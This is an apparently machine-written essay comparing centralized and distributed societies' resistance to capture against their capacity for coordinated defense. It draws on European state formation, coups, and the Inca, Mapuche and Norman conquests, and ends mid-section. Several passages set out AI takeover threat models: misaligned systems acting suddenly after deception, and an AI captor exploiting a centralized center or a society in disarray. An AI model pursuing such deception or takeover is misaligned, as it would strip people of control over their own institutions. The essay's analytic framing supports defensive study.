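# Centralized and Distributed Societies Under Attack: Resistance to Capture Against Capacity for Coordinated Defense

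## What does a society trade when it centralizes its defense?

In some societies, a single government makes all binding decisions about defense. It sets the taxes, commands the army and directs the officials. In others, provinces, cities, firms or allied states hold part of that authority and can use it without permission. Scholars of war, state formation and military coups have long asked which arrangement leaves people safer from attack. Advanced artificial intelligence changes the question, because the attacker might one day be a machine that works faster than governments do.

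One argument for centralizing defense is that a single center can act for everybody. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) describes how a state that runs its territory from one point can concentrate its resources against one opponent at a time, even when its opponents have more in total. Mann was writing about opponents inside the country, but the same reasoning applies to invaders, and it is consistent with Charles Tilly's thesis that European rulers built strong states largely to fight wars.

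The other claim is that whoever seizes a single center may get everything it commands. The strategist Edward Luttwak based a how-to manual, *Coup d'État* (revised edition, 2016), on this idea. He writes that the essence of a coup is to take power inside the state's main decision-making center and use it to control the whole nation. If both claims hold, a society that centralizes its defense gains the ability to act as a unit but becomes easier to seize.

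### The basic terms

*Centralization* is the degree to which one authority decides for the whole society and commands its money, force and administration. The Soviet Union was highly centralized. Mann, writing while it still existed, judged that it could control its provincial agents in a way no earlier state could, and that even rival factions could fight only at the top of the hierarchy.

*Fragmentation* is the division of that authority among several centers that need not obey one another. Medieval western Europe is the usual example. Kings governed largely through magnates, clergy and towns, who supplied the administration on terms they had agreed to. Mann estimates that even the strongest twelfth-century state took less than 2 percent of national product, though it may not be possible to measure national product for that period. He also estimates that such a state called out at most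 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only 30 days.

A *distributed society* has many centers that can act on their own, whether or not they cooperate. When they do cooperate, they can mount a *coordinated defense*, in which many parts of a society pool their resources and follow one plan against the same attack. For example, a league of cities that each guard their own harbor is a distributed society without a coordinated defense. If the cities put all their ships under one admiral, the league gains a coordinated defense and is still a distributed society.

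*Capture* means taking control of a society's decision center so that its apparatus keeps working, but for the captor. Hafez al-Assad did this in Syria in 1970, after more than a dozen earlier coups there, and founded a family dynasty. *Conquest* is broader and means bringing a society under outside control by any route, including defeating it part by part. A society that is nearly impossible to capture can still be easy to conquer. Early in the twentieth century, a sheikh and a number of tribal chiefs ran Khuzestan, in southwestern Persia, as nominal subjects of the government in Tehran. Khuzestan had no single government to capture, but Reza Khan, the cavalry officer who made himself shah, still brought the region under control and disarmed the chiefs.

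### Who decides, how much the state can do, and who could carry on

Arguments about strong and weak states often conflate three things: who makes the decisions, *state capacity* (the state's ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions across its territory), and how many independent centers could carry on if one fell.

Mann distinguished the first two by dividing state power into two kinds. *Despotic power* is the range of actions that rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". *Infrastructural power* is the ability to get decisions carried out throughout the country. Mann's Red Queen can have anyone beheaded, but only if the person is nearby. Historic emperors were in roughly the same position. The Roman emperor's authority was almost unlimited in principle, but ancient armies could march only 60 to 100 miles without fresh supplies,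 so he ruled most places through local notables. A modern tax office is the reverse case, since its officials can deduct tax from a wage before the worker receives it but cannot change the tax rate.

Since either kind of power can be strong or weak, Mann got four types of state:

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval western Europe | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
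| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

The upper right cell, the bureaucratic state, matters most for defense. Groups outside the government largely control what such a state decides, and officials can enforce those decisions almost anywhere within the day. The state is strong even though its leaders cannot rule as they please.

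Capacity can mean more than one thing. *State Infrastructural Power*, an article on measuring Mann's concept, finds three readings of it in his work: what the central state can do, how far across the territory it reaches, and how it affects society. The gap between the first two can be serious for defense. In 1901 the shah granted a British company the right to look for oil. The company soon found that Tehran had very little control over the land where the oil was, and it ended up paying the local sheikh for protection.

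Neither half of Mann's distinction measures how many other governments within a country could keep working if its capital were paralyzed. The United States and Britain belong in the same cell of his table, yet an attacker who paralyzed Washington would still face fifty state governments with their own governors, taxes and police. Britain has far fewer bodies of that kind outside London. The third question therefore can't be answered just by knowing that a country is a democracy with an efficient civil service.

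### When seizing the center yields the whole

Quinlivan (1999), in a study of how rulers protect themselves against coups, credits Luttwak's book with shaping nearly everyone's thinking on the subject. Luttwak's definition, which Quinlivan quotes, is that plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to push the government out of control of the rest. A coup captures a whole society only if the attacker can reach the center, the apparatus obeys whoever holds the center, and no other body can take over the center's work.

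Guards and walls partly determine how hard it is to seize a state's center, but a plotter first has to find where power actually lies, which may be in another country. Luttwak argues that a coup is possible only if the target state is substantially independent. After Israel defeated Egypt in June 1967, Egypt depended on the Soviet Union for weapons and much of its food, and Moscow had gained a say in choosing senior officers. If a group had seized Cairo against Soviet wishes, Moscow could have cut off its supplies. Luttwak thinks no coup was possible in Iraq after the American invasion of 2003, because a great power had its own army in the country.

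The classic account of obedience is Max Weber's chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1968). Weber's modern official has a salary, a narrow specialty and a loyalty to the office rather than to any person. He is a cog, and can normally neither start the machine nor stop it. Only the people at the very top can do that. It follows that the machine will work for anyone who gains control of it, and Weber did not shrink from the conclusion: an enemy who occupies the country merely needs to change the top officials. He adds a story about Bismarck, who spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him and then saw with surprise, when he resigned, that they went on administering their offices as before. Feudal orders, which rest on personal loyalty, don't change hands so smoothly. (Machiavelli had drawn a related contrast, between kingdoms that are hard to take and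 kingdoms that are hard to hold.)

Weber's account implies that the British civil service would be valuable to anyone who seized it. Luttwak writes that nothing prevents a coup in the United Kingdom, but that the plotters would probably not last long, because the public and the bureaucracy understand the legal basis of government and would act to restore it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Weber's occupier has taken the territory and left officials no lawful government within reach to return to, while Luttwak's plotters have defeated nobody and everyone knows who should be in charge. Willingness to resist can also decline. In Luttwak's telling, after twenty years of war and a long run of governments that lasted weeks or months, France had become so politically inert by 1958 that it was vulnerable to a coup. Obedience to a usurper therefore varies between countries and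 over time, and a defender can hope to influence it.

It may also vary with technology. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that states have always needed people to staff their police, armies and offices, and those people can question or refuse orders. They expect AI to weaken this check, since a government that has automated its security forces no longer needs the consent of the people who used to serve in them. They worry mostly about governments gradually ceasing to serve their citizens' interests. But an apparatus in which no one can refuse orders is also the kind Weber described, and it would serve a captor as readily as a lawful ruler.

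In the Congo just after independence, other bodies took over the work of the central government. The constitution described a unitary state, but between 1960 and 1964 the central government lost control of most provinces. Luttwak lists four contenders in the province of South Kasai alone: traditional chiefs with tribal warriors, a self-declared king whose troops had Belgian officers, a mining company with money and aircraft, and the central government, with some inexperienced administrators and a few unenthusiastic army units. Anyone who seized the capital would have gained one of the weakest positions in the struggle for power.

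The Congo's weak center made it hard to capture, but that weakness was also a disaster. Power held outside the center can protect a society from a captor and still be useless, or hostile, when the society has to defend itself. The province of Katanga, with money from a mining company, built up artillery, combat jets and a mercenary force, and used them to secede. Weber warns about the opposite situation, in which people depend on a trained administration. They cannot easily improvise a substitute, and if its work stops the result is chaos. A heavily administered country therefore needs spare centers that are staffed and practiced before anyone has to rely on them.

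A defender who can break any one of the three conditions can prevent a captor from taking control of the whole society, but each way of doing so is likely to weaken coordinated defense. Officials who would stop to ask whether a usurper's order is lawful may also hesitate over a genuine order in an emergency. Spare centers need money and people that the main center could have used.

### What would make the tradeoff false

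The tradeoff would be false if some design improved coordinated defense without giving a captor more to take over, or gave a captor less to take over without weakening the defense.

Mann's theory gives a reason to doubt that such designs are common. In his account, social groups give resources to a central state because it does something useful for them, such as commanding an army. Responding quickly and flexibly requires a few decision-makers, who tend to stay in post, and the same arrangement makes the state hard for its founders to control. Mann doesn't treat this loss of control as automatic. He cites anthropological work on early societies that took great care to stop their war leaders from becoming permanent rulers, and he notes that western European monarchs sought absolute power but in the long run failed to get it, even as their states grew far more capable.

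Britain is the obvious possible counterexample. Luttwak thinks plotters could not hold it. Mann thinks it reached a higher level of social mobilization in the Second World War than either Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union, which had probably given up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power. If Luttwak and Mann are right, consent gave Britain both resistance to capture and capacity for defense.

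This evidence is suggestive but thin. Mann makes the comparison in a parenthesis, without figures. Luttwak predicts what would happen after a coup that nobody has carried out. Wartime Britain had one cabinet and one treasury, so the case supports rule by consent much more than it supports having many centers of power.

There is also evidence that state capacity is dangerous whoever holds it. *State Power and Staying Power*, an article on why some authoritarian regimes last, argues that an effective state apparatus helps such rulers by coercing their rivals, collecting revenue, registering citizens and making people dependent on them. A government organizing a national defense would want at least the revenue and the registration. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), which applies Mann's terms to the United States, raises the possibility that infrastructural power is used for despotic ends in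 wartime. A democracy that builds a very capable state therefore builds most of what a despot would need, even though it gives no one despotic power.

Many societies are both easy to capture and bad at coordinating their defense. Luttwak's easiest targets are poor states where a small elite holds all the power, and Mann's imperial states had rulers with vast authority but little reach. A country in that position can probably improve both its defense and its resistance to capture for a good while before it has to choose between them.

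### Misaligned AI, and why speed matters

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious. For example, a system trained to earn high marks from human reviewers may learn to produce work that merely looks right to them. This is a nuisance in a system that drafts reports, but it could be catastrophic in one that runs a power grid or an air-defense network. An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, unlike the control that many human usurpers have seized and then lost.

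Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two routes to such a loss. In the abrupt route, which most writing on the subject focuses on, misaligned systems act suddenly to secure a decisive advantage, possibly after a period of deception. In the gradual route, which they think people neglect, firms and governments hand over one task after another because machines do it better or more cheaply, and no system has to plan a takeover. A comparison of defenses is most useful for the abrupt route because that route more closely resembles an attack.

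This attacker differs from earlier ones in how fast it might act. *Response delay* is the time from the start of an attack to effective action against it. For most of history, attackers were about as slow as defenders. An army that could march fewer than a hundred miles without new supplies needed several campaigning seasons, or long negotiations with local allies, to get much further. Legislatures, alliances and military reserves all developed when a serious threat to a whole society usually took weeks or months to arrive. A misaligned AI might allow only days or hours, though this is a planning assumption that nobody has measured. It is based on software's ability to copy itself quickly and work without rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect even ordinary AI labor to become too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely.

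Very short warning is a reason to prefer a single center, since many centers would have no time to confer. But it also weakens the protection that Luttwak saw in Britain, where officials and the public would undo a coup after the plotters had taken power. A human junta that lasts a week in London can do limited permanent harm, but a captor that needed only a few hours would have a much better chance of doing such harm before it was removed.

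## Do centralized states mobilize more and faster than fragmented ones?

A society benefits from taking on the risk of a single center only if that center brings more force to its defense, or brings it sooner. Most of the evidence comes from Europe between about 1500 and 1800, when some rulers built tax offices and standing armies, others did not, and the gap between them grew very large. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) reports that Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and about 5 percent of it in 1780. Soon afterwards, Poland's neighbors finished dividing its territory among themselves, and it ceased to exist as a state.

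### How war built administrations

The standard explanation is Charles Tilly's, usually quoted as "war made the state, and the state made war." In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1982) argues that a lord who wants to beat his rivals needs men, weapons, food and transport, or the money to buy them, and takes these from the population he controls. To do this year after year, he needs people who can assess, collect and keep accounts, and he must remove or buy off the local magnates who live off the same population. Supplying and paying the army requires more offices.

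British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. After a wartime jump like this, taxes and spending tend to settle well above their old level, which economists call a ratchet effect. A ruler who ends one war with more revenue can fight the next on a larger scale, and neighbors without similar revenue risk losing their territory to him. In Tilly's account, rulers created the national state without intending to, as a by-product of trying to win wars.

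Removing the great lords was the step that matters most for the tradeoff between defense and capture. Early kings could not fight without lords who brought their own troops, but those lords were also the king's rivals and his enemies' potential allies. The Tudors broke up the lords' bands of armed retainers and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began pulling down the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s. These changes made internal peace more secure. Before the seventeenth century, the regency of a child king reliably brought civil war, but the French regency that began in 1715 brought no armed uprising.

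But the magnates had also been backup centers of military power. The Percy and Dacre families kept armies and castles along the Scottish border, where they threatened the English Crown but also protected it from Scottish invaders. The Tudors eventually brought them under control too. A king who disarms such families has more under his command but leaves fewer people who could keep fighting without him.

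Tilly wrote that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", and it is best read as a proposed mechanism with illustrations. The illustrations show that a large revenue did not always need a large administration. Prussia, with few people to tax, built an immense administration to match its neighbors' armies. England could tax its commercial economy with a fairly small one, and Holland collected high taxes with one that Tilly found amazingly small.

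### Three paths, and the Dutch exception

Tilly's later book, *Coercion, Capital and European States* (1990), allowed for these differences. *A Millennium of European State Formation*, Stuurman's (1995) long review of the book, summarizes its three paths. On the *coercion-intensive* path, rulers of farming regions with little money in circulation took what they needed by force, usually through landlords who kept a share. On the *capital-intensive* path, typical of city-states, merchants supplied credit and taxes, but the population was too small to support a great power. *Capitalized coercion* combined the two: a territorial ruler gained access to rich cities without being at their mercy, as in Britain and France. These states had authority, money and people, and they outlasted the others. Europe had more than 1,000 independent polities around the year 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century.

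The Dutch Republic is closest to the capital-intensive path, though it was much bigger than a city-state. It lay in Europe's belt of dense, independent towns and remained a federation in which, according to Stuurman, the burghers kept considerable autonomy. This distributed society mobilized extremely well for a long time. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) compares the central revenues of twelve European states. By the end of the eighteenth century, Dutch revenue per head exceeded 20 days of an unskilled worker's wages, the highest of the twelve.

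The Dutch also turned money into military force. According to figures that Gennaioli and Voth reproduce, the Republic had about 176,000 soldiers and sailors in 1700, while England, with far more people, had 191,000. By 1780 the Dutch total had dropped to 49,000, while England's had barely changed. So a federation could match a kingdom for a while, but it could also have a small military despite very high revenue per head. Tax revenue can therefore be a poor stand-in for defense.

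### Why war sometimes discourages state-building

Tilly's mechanism doesn't explain why medieval Europe, which was also at war much of the time, did not produce strong central states. Gennaioli and Voth think the difference lies in how much the outcome of wars depended on money. Cannon could knock down medieval walls, so rulers paid for a new type of fortress with thick earthen bulwarks, and for permanent, drilled armies to attack and defend it, a change historians call the Military Revolution. Gennaioli and Voth's model shows why a ruler might not have bothered to build a state before then.

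Local power holders in each country initially collect and keep the taxes. The ruler can centralize a district by crushing its power holder or buying him off. He starts with the districts that resist least, so each additional one costs more. Centralizing enough districts to collect revenue R per period costs him cR² in total, where c is larger in a divided country than in a cohesive one. In a peaceful world he collects R for two periods, so his net gain is 2R − cR², which is largest when R = 1/c.

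War changes the return on this investment. The ruler now spends the first period's revenue on fighting, and in the second period the winner takes the revenue of both countries. With armies of equal size, ruler 1 beats ruler 2 with probability

R₁^λ / (R₁^λ + R₂^λ)

where λ measures how much money matters. If λ is 0 the war is a coin toss whatever anyone spends. If λ is 1, a ruler with twice his opponent's revenue wins two times in three, and if λ is 3 he wins eight times in nine.

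Suppose the two countries are equally cohesive and war comes with probability θ. When neither ruler can do better by changing his plans, each collects

R = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

The formula is easiest to understand at the extreme where war is certain and money is useless (θ = 1, λ = 0). Each ruler then builds only a quarter of what he would build in peacetime. In peace an extra unit of revenue is worth two units to him, one per period. In war the army consumes the first unit and he has only an even chance of keeping the second, so the investment is worth half a unit. At λ = 1 he builds half as much as in peace. War makes him build more only if λ is above 3. (The proof that such an equilibrium exists covers values of λ up to 1. For higher values Gennaioli and Voth switch to a simplified, linear version of the contest.)

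In the linear version of the model, one country is more divided than the other. When money matters little in war, the threat of war makes both rulers build less than they would in peace. When it matters moderately, the cohesive country builds more than in peace, but the divided one still builds less because its ruler expects to lose whatever he creates. When it matters enough, both build more. The model's most striking prediction, that divided states give up competing and cut their revenue as money becomes more important, holds only if the divided country is also considerably worse at fighting.

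The model may overstate a divided society's disadvantage against a common threat. It assumes that local power holders are too small to act together and that they resist taxes as hard in wartime as in peacetime. That is reasonable for early modern wars, many of which princes fought for glory and territory. A provincial lord might not much care which king he paid, but he might willingly pay to stop an enemy who meant to destroy everyone. Gennaioli and Voth acknowledge that larger power holders could unite for or against the king, but they leave the question for later work.

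### The evidence from 374 battles

To test whether money came to matter more in war, Gennaioli and Voth examined how often the side with the larger tax revenue won in 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, it won more often than it lost, and even more often when the revenue gap was wide.

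The main regression uses 257 of the battles. An increase of one standard deviation in the log of the revenue ratio is associated with a rise in the richer side's chance of success from 0.545 to 0.628. That is a useful advantage, but the richer side still loses or draws more than a third of the time. Differences in population had no consistent effect, which fits the idea that success depended on the money a ruler could actually collect.

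The evidence for a change over time is weaker. The estimated effect of revenue is larger and more precise after 1650, but the earlier estimate rests on only 38 battles, against 215 for the later one, and is too imprecise to show that the two periods differ. Gennaioli and Voth call the later effect "highly significant", although in their own table it is significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest of the usual tests. They say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory and do not claim to identify causes. A state with good generals and a thriving economy might have had both more revenue and more victories.

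Some evidence suggests that divided states fell behind. Gennaioli and Voth scored states as divided or cohesive by their area, their ethnic mix and the number of separate states on their territory in 1300. The chance that a divided state's taxes would fall relative to wages from one half-century to the next was 12.5 percent before 1650 and 33 percent after. For cohesive states, it rose from zero to 12.5 percent. But a regression on 53 observations, each covering one state in one period, suggests that divided states as a group also raised more revenue when money mattered more, though the effect was less than half as strong as for cohesive states. The claim that divided states dropped out therefore fits Poland and the Ottoman Empire much better than it fits divided states in general.

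The model and the tax figures count only revenue that reached the center. In the model, a ruler gets nothing from a district he has not centralized. Real districts had town walls, militias and lords with armed followers, and some of these would have helped resist an invader without any money from the royal treasury. Centralized states have more central revenue almost by definition, so battles are more informative than tax figures because their outcomes also depend on forces that central revenue didn't fund.

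### War made states larger

If the mechanism is right, states that were already strong should also have gained territory through war. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues tested this in *War Did Make States* (2023) by matching maps of European borders, at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790, with a list of 346 wars between states. They counted a territorial gain as war-related only if the state that gained the land and the state that lost it had fought on opposite sides.

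Over those three centuries, the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 to 23 percent. Large states expanded somewhat in peacetime and much faster in war. Gaining land through war also seemed to make a state more likely to gain more. That pattern held when the researchers compared pairs of states, but it disappeared when they compared each state only with its own past. The evidence on losses was weaker than that on gains.

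The great powers expanded in very different ways. Prussia grew mainly by war. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting, and the Habsburgs gained much of their early empire through marriage before they took large territories from the Ottomans.

Scott Abramson, whose border maps Cederman and colleagues reuse, had earlier reached a more skeptical conclusion. He found that the typical state shrank over time and that large states were more likely to disappear than small ones. Cederman and colleagues also find that large states were more likely to disappear overall, but that small states were the more likely to disappear in wartime. Dynastic unions may explain much of the difference, since they could end even a large state without a war.

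Like Gennaioli and Voth, Cederman and colleagues say that their data do not allow clean identification of causes. They also measure size rather than centralization. Most large states before the French Revolution were patchworks of provinces with their own privileges, and their rulers governed through local elites. Russia and the Habsburg Empire expanded enormously without ever successfully imposing direct rule. War clearly favored large states, but we can't tell from the maps whether it favored centralized states over others of similar size.

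### Did a strong treasury need an unchecked ruler?

If mobilization requires a single treasury but not an unchecked ruler, a society could improve its defense without creating an office that would give a captor unlimited power. To examine this, Karaman and Pamuk compared states whose assemblies had a say over taxes with states whose assemblies did not, decade by decade from 1500 to 1800.

War raised central revenue. Each additional casualty per thousand inhabitants per year was associated with about two more days' wages in tax per head, compared with an average of about seven. Urbanization also raised revenue, but regime type alone made no clear difference.

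The effect of an assembly on war revenue depended on the economy. War raised revenue more in urban, commercial societies where there was an assembly, and in rural societies where the ruler could act without one. Karaman and Pamuk attribute this to the interests of the elites. Merchants often stood to gain from a strong navy and wars over trade, and their wealth was hard for a king to seize, so an assembly gave them a place to agree on terms and pay. Landlords depended on their own power to coerce peasants, which a royal monopoly of force threatened, so an assembly gave them a place to organize against the tax.

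Mark Dincecco's 2009 work, as Gennaioli and Voth summarize it, found that constrained governments in Europe taxed more than fragmented or absolutist ones between 1650 and 1913. This may differ from Karaman and Pamuk's result because of the choice of countries. Karaman and Pamuk note that earlier statistical work, including Dincecco's, concentrated on western Europe, and the west had more of the towns and trade that made assemblies useful. The period may also matter, since Dincecco's runs through the nineteenth century, when states had begun to tax for public services as well as war.

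In Gennaioli and Voth's model, limits on a ruler could raise his income by making his promises to local elites credible. If the elites can count on a share of the taxes, they have less to lose from centralization and resist it less. Total tax revenue then grows, which could leave the ruler with more income even though he keeps a smaller share.

These findings give firmer support to the British example, where consent seems to have accompanied both strength and resistance to a coup, but only for commercial societies and only regarding control of a single treasury. An assembly that votes taxes can refuse to fund a usurper, but the provinces may still be unable to defend themselves if he dissolves it.

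Assemblies also could not count on surviving the wars they funded. Tilly argues that rulers who needed money had to bargain, and that bargaining strengthened representative institutions. Stuurman objects that the opposite mostly happened. Military effort weakened the assemblies of seventeenth-century France and helped create absolutism in Prussia. England's parliament won its struggle with the king partly because England, as an island, could do without a standing army, and parliament built up the country's military power only afterwards. If Stuurman is right, preparing for war tends to destroy the limits on rulers that would later make it safer to give them military power.

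### What the critics say

Some critics doubt that rulers needed an administration to mobilize. Armies before 1500 consisted largely of mercenaries, and kings commissioned privateers and borrowed from bankers who also collected the royal taxes under contract. France sold the right to collect taxes until the Revolution and still raised much more than before. A ruler with cash or credit could therefore hire much of what Tilly thought he had to build. Cederman and colleagues reply that most great powers had professional standing armies in the period before the French Revolution. That is a good answer for the eighteenth century, but it doesn't explain how the earlier winners got ahead.

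Others point to wars that weakened states. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues that war sometimes interrupted territorial growth, and she gives the medieval Church much of the credit for European institutions. Religious civil wars halted French expansion for decades after 1550. Gennaioli and Voth's figures support the critics for the period before 1650. In those years, a state's revenue tended to grow unusually slowly when its neighbors fought a lot, whether the state was cohesive or divided. Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma attribute the falling number of states mainly to changes in how royal families passed on their lands. Hendrik Spruyt accepts that war mattered but notes that weak states often survived through alliances and bargaining, without matching their rivals' armies. This is especially relevant to distributed societies, because alliances let separate centers pool their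 strength.

The evidence outside Europe is even more mixed. Huang and Kang, cited by Cederman and colleagues, find that states in East Asia formed more by copying and learning from one another than by fighting. Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato find that war in Africa produced states that taxed effectively but also had high levels of internal conflict. Gennaioli and Voth list China's Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BC, among the eras in which constant war failed to create strong central states, while Cederman and colleagues cite China as a place where conquest continued until only one empire was left.

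The Ottoman and Ming empires may be the most useful exceptions, because they suggest when centralizing is worthwhile. Both faced nomads, against whom gunpowder weapons worked much less well, and Gennaioli and Voth think their rulers therefore had less reason to build a uniform tax system. On this view, the value of a central treasury depends on whether military spending can stop the enemy.

### More is not the same as faster

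Although incomplete, the European evidence makes it likely that centralized states could put more money and larger forces into a long war, at least once warfare had become expensive. There is very little evidence on whether they could respond sooner, because none of the studies measures response delay. Gennaioli and Voth track taxation in half-century steps, Karaman and Pamuk work in decades, and Cederman and colleagues check borders every five years. Battle records give the date and the winner, but not how long either side took to get its army there.

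There are suggestive examples on both sides. In 1588 England met the Spanish Armada with an assortment of converted merchant ships, while after 1650 it and other naval powers kept large numbers of warships ready for the next conflict. Central funding seems to have made them faster to mobilize. But on the Scottish border, the Percys and Dacres were already there with their own men when raiders crossed, whereas a royal army would have had to march there.

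The warships were ready because the state had paid for them years earlier. In an attack that lasts a week, a society would have to fight with the forces it had on the first day. A tax system that takes two generations to build would help only if the state had already spent the revenue on forces that could act at once.

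## Do centralized states fall more easily to conquerors?

The taxes and officials that help a centralized state fight can also serve whoever defeats it. In the strongest version of this argument, a conqueror who removes the ruler gains the rest of the country with little further effort, because the officials will keep working for whoever holds the top office, as Weber expected. In a country with many rulers, the conqueror has to defeat or buy off each of them. An article in Mises Wire, an outlet that campaigns against big government, extends this into a general rule that defeating a state can change more if the state is big and its power is concentrated.

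Machiavelli gives a more careful version in *The Prince*, written around 1513. He argues that the Ottoman sultan rules through servants whom he appoints and moves as he likes, so an invader will find nobody inside to help him. But once the invader has destroyed the sultan's army and family, he has nothing left to fear. The king of France rules among lords who have loyal subjects of their own, so an invader easily finds an ally among them but then has endless trouble with the others.

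Machiavelli was therefore talking about both the chance that a society falls and how much it loses, and for how long, if it does. The general rule doesn't separate the two. Suppose a centralized state has a 1 in 10 chance of falling and would lose everything, while a league of cities has a 4 in 10 chance of losing a quarter of its members. The average loss is a tenth in both cases, but the league is better off if its surviving cities can win back the lost ones, since nobody would be left to win back the centralized state.

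### The Incas and the Mapuche

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. That November, in the town of Cajamarca, he ambushed and seized the ruler, Atahualpa, who had come to meet him. Atahualpa offered a ransom in gold and silver, and for months his subjects carried it to Cajamarca on his orders. This is a clear example of capture, since officials hundreds of miles away were obeying a hostage. According to *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?*, Pizarro had Atahualpa baptized and executed once there seemed to be little more to extract. The Spaniards then took the capital, Cusco, about a year after the ambush, and installed rulers of their own choosing.

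Further south, in what is now Chile, the Spaniards met the Mapuche, who had many chiefs but no king and no capital. The Spaniards won the early fighting. But the Mapuche killed one Spanish governor in 1553 and another in 1598, and after the second killing they destroyed seven Spanish towns, more than half of the colony's settlements. Spain eventually accepted a frontier and made treaties with them. *Reflections on Araucanian/Mapuche Resilience, Independence, and Ethnomorphosis in Colonial (and Present-Day) Chile* (Dillehay, 2016) puts their successful resistance to Spain at more than 250 years. The independent Chilean state finally conquered them in a campaign that ended in 1883.

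The Incas had fared no better than the Spaniards. Country Studies' *Precolumbian Civilizations* dates their attempts at conquest to 1460 and 1491, when they built forts in central Chile but could not colonize the region. Since two very different empires failed against the same people, Spanish incompetence probably does not explain the failure.

The contrast with the Incas is still much less clear-cut than it looks. Pizarro arrived at the end of a war of succession that had begun in the mid-1520s. Atahualpa had only just defeated his half-brother, and many conquered peoples had used the war to reassert their independence. The empire itself dated only from the 1430s. Hariri (2012), in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, stresses that the Inca state was young and that many of its subject tribes actively helped the Spaniards, much as Cortés had found allies against the Aztecs. On this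 account, the Incas' problem was a single center that much of the population did not want.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo treats Pizarro's success as a precedent for AI takeover, since a tiny force with some advantages defeated a vastly larger society. He later accepted that such takeovers depended on the target already being in disarray, though he thought such disarray was fairly common. If he is right, a centralized society is most exposed during a disputed succession, when people already disagree about whom to obey.

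Disease also complicates the comparison. European epidemics spread most easily where people lived close together, and in the Americas those places often had states. Hariri cites the historian Daniel Headrick's view that hunter-gatherers there were less vulnerable to these diseases than dense populations. An epidemic could therefore make centralized societies look politically fragile when they were vulnerable because of crowding.

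The Incas also lasted longer than the story of the 168 suggests. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled in 1536, besieged Cusco and then withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba. His successors ruled a small Inca state there until the Spaniards captured and killed the last of them in 1572. This new center kept the resistance alive but could not regain the empire's old administration. The Spaniards took forty years to end the dynasty, although they had controlled most of the empire's people and wealth long before then.

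The Mapuche had rain, forests and rivers on their side, and less that Spain wanted. Peru had rich silver mines and a large population used to owing its rulers labor, whereas in southern Chile Spain faced a costly war for farmland and a little gold. Dillehay attributes the Mapuche's success to a "confederated proto-state", meaning that their separate groups built institutions for acting together. They are therefore good evidence that a society can coordinate its defense without creating a ruler whom an enemy could take hostage, but not that it can do without coordination.

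The historian Alistair Hennessy sees a wider pattern in the Americas, where the centralized Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly while nomadic and jungle peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. But the farming empires and jungle peoples also differed in wealth, population density and terrain. Societies without a king were not reliably safe, either. Hariri notes that the tribes of Brazil fought the Portuguese ferociously but fought one another just as much, and the Portuguese took their land.

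### England, Wales and Ireland

England in 1066 was one of the best-organized kingdoms in Europe. It had shires with royal sheriffs, and its kings had collected a national land tax, the geld, for generations. On October 14 William of Normandy defeated King Harold at Hastings, where Harold and two of his brothers died. The remaining leaders chose a teenage prince, Edgar, as king, but gave up within weeks, and William took the crown on Christmas Day. By 1071 he had put down the last serious English revolts. He kept collecting the geld, and in 1086 his officials used the shire courts to compile Domesday Book, a survey of landholding across most of the country. It shows that by then Normans and their allies held nearly all the great estates.

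Wales had several princes and no comparable administration. Norman lords began invading soon after Hastings and took much of the lowland south, but the mountainous northwest stayed under Welsh rulers until Edward I conquered it in 1282 and 1283, more than two centuries later. Conquering Ireland took even longer. Anglo-Norman adventurers landed in 1169, and Henry II followed in 1171. In 1175 he made a treaty with the Irish high king, Rory O'Connor, who accepted him as overlord. The treaty soon broke down, partly because O'Connor could not make the other Irish kings keep it. By the late fifteenth century the English government controlled little beyond the area around Dublin, and it did not control the whole island until 1603.

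The Irish treaty illustrates the mechanism especially well. Henry won the submission of Ireland's highest-ranking ruler but gained very little, because that ruler had so little authority.

Wales may offer a comparison between divided and centralized rule. In 1267 the English Crown recognized Llywelyn ap Gruffudd as Prince of Wales, and he tried to bring the other Welsh lords under one government. English troops killed him in December 1282, and organized resistance ended within a few months, although Wales had earlier held out for two centuries under many princes. Centralization may have contributed to the collapse, but Edward I also committed far more men and money than earlier English kings had, and some Welsh lords fought on his side.

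How much each conqueror wanted the land may matter as much as how the defenders governed themselves. William risked everything to take England, which was rich and would make him a king. His successors usually cared more about their possessions in France than about Wales, and Henry II spent only about six months in Ireland before he left to deal with other problems. English resistance was also weak partly for reasons that had little to do with centralized government. Harold had fought off a Norwegian invasion in the north less than three weeks before Hastings, and William claimed to be the lawful heir, which gave officials a reason to serve him.

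Even in England, where centralized administration shortened the conquest from centuries to about five years, taking the center did not end resistance. The north rebelled repeatedly, and William subdued it by burning crops and villages across Yorkshire in the winter of 1069–70.

### What an occupier can collect

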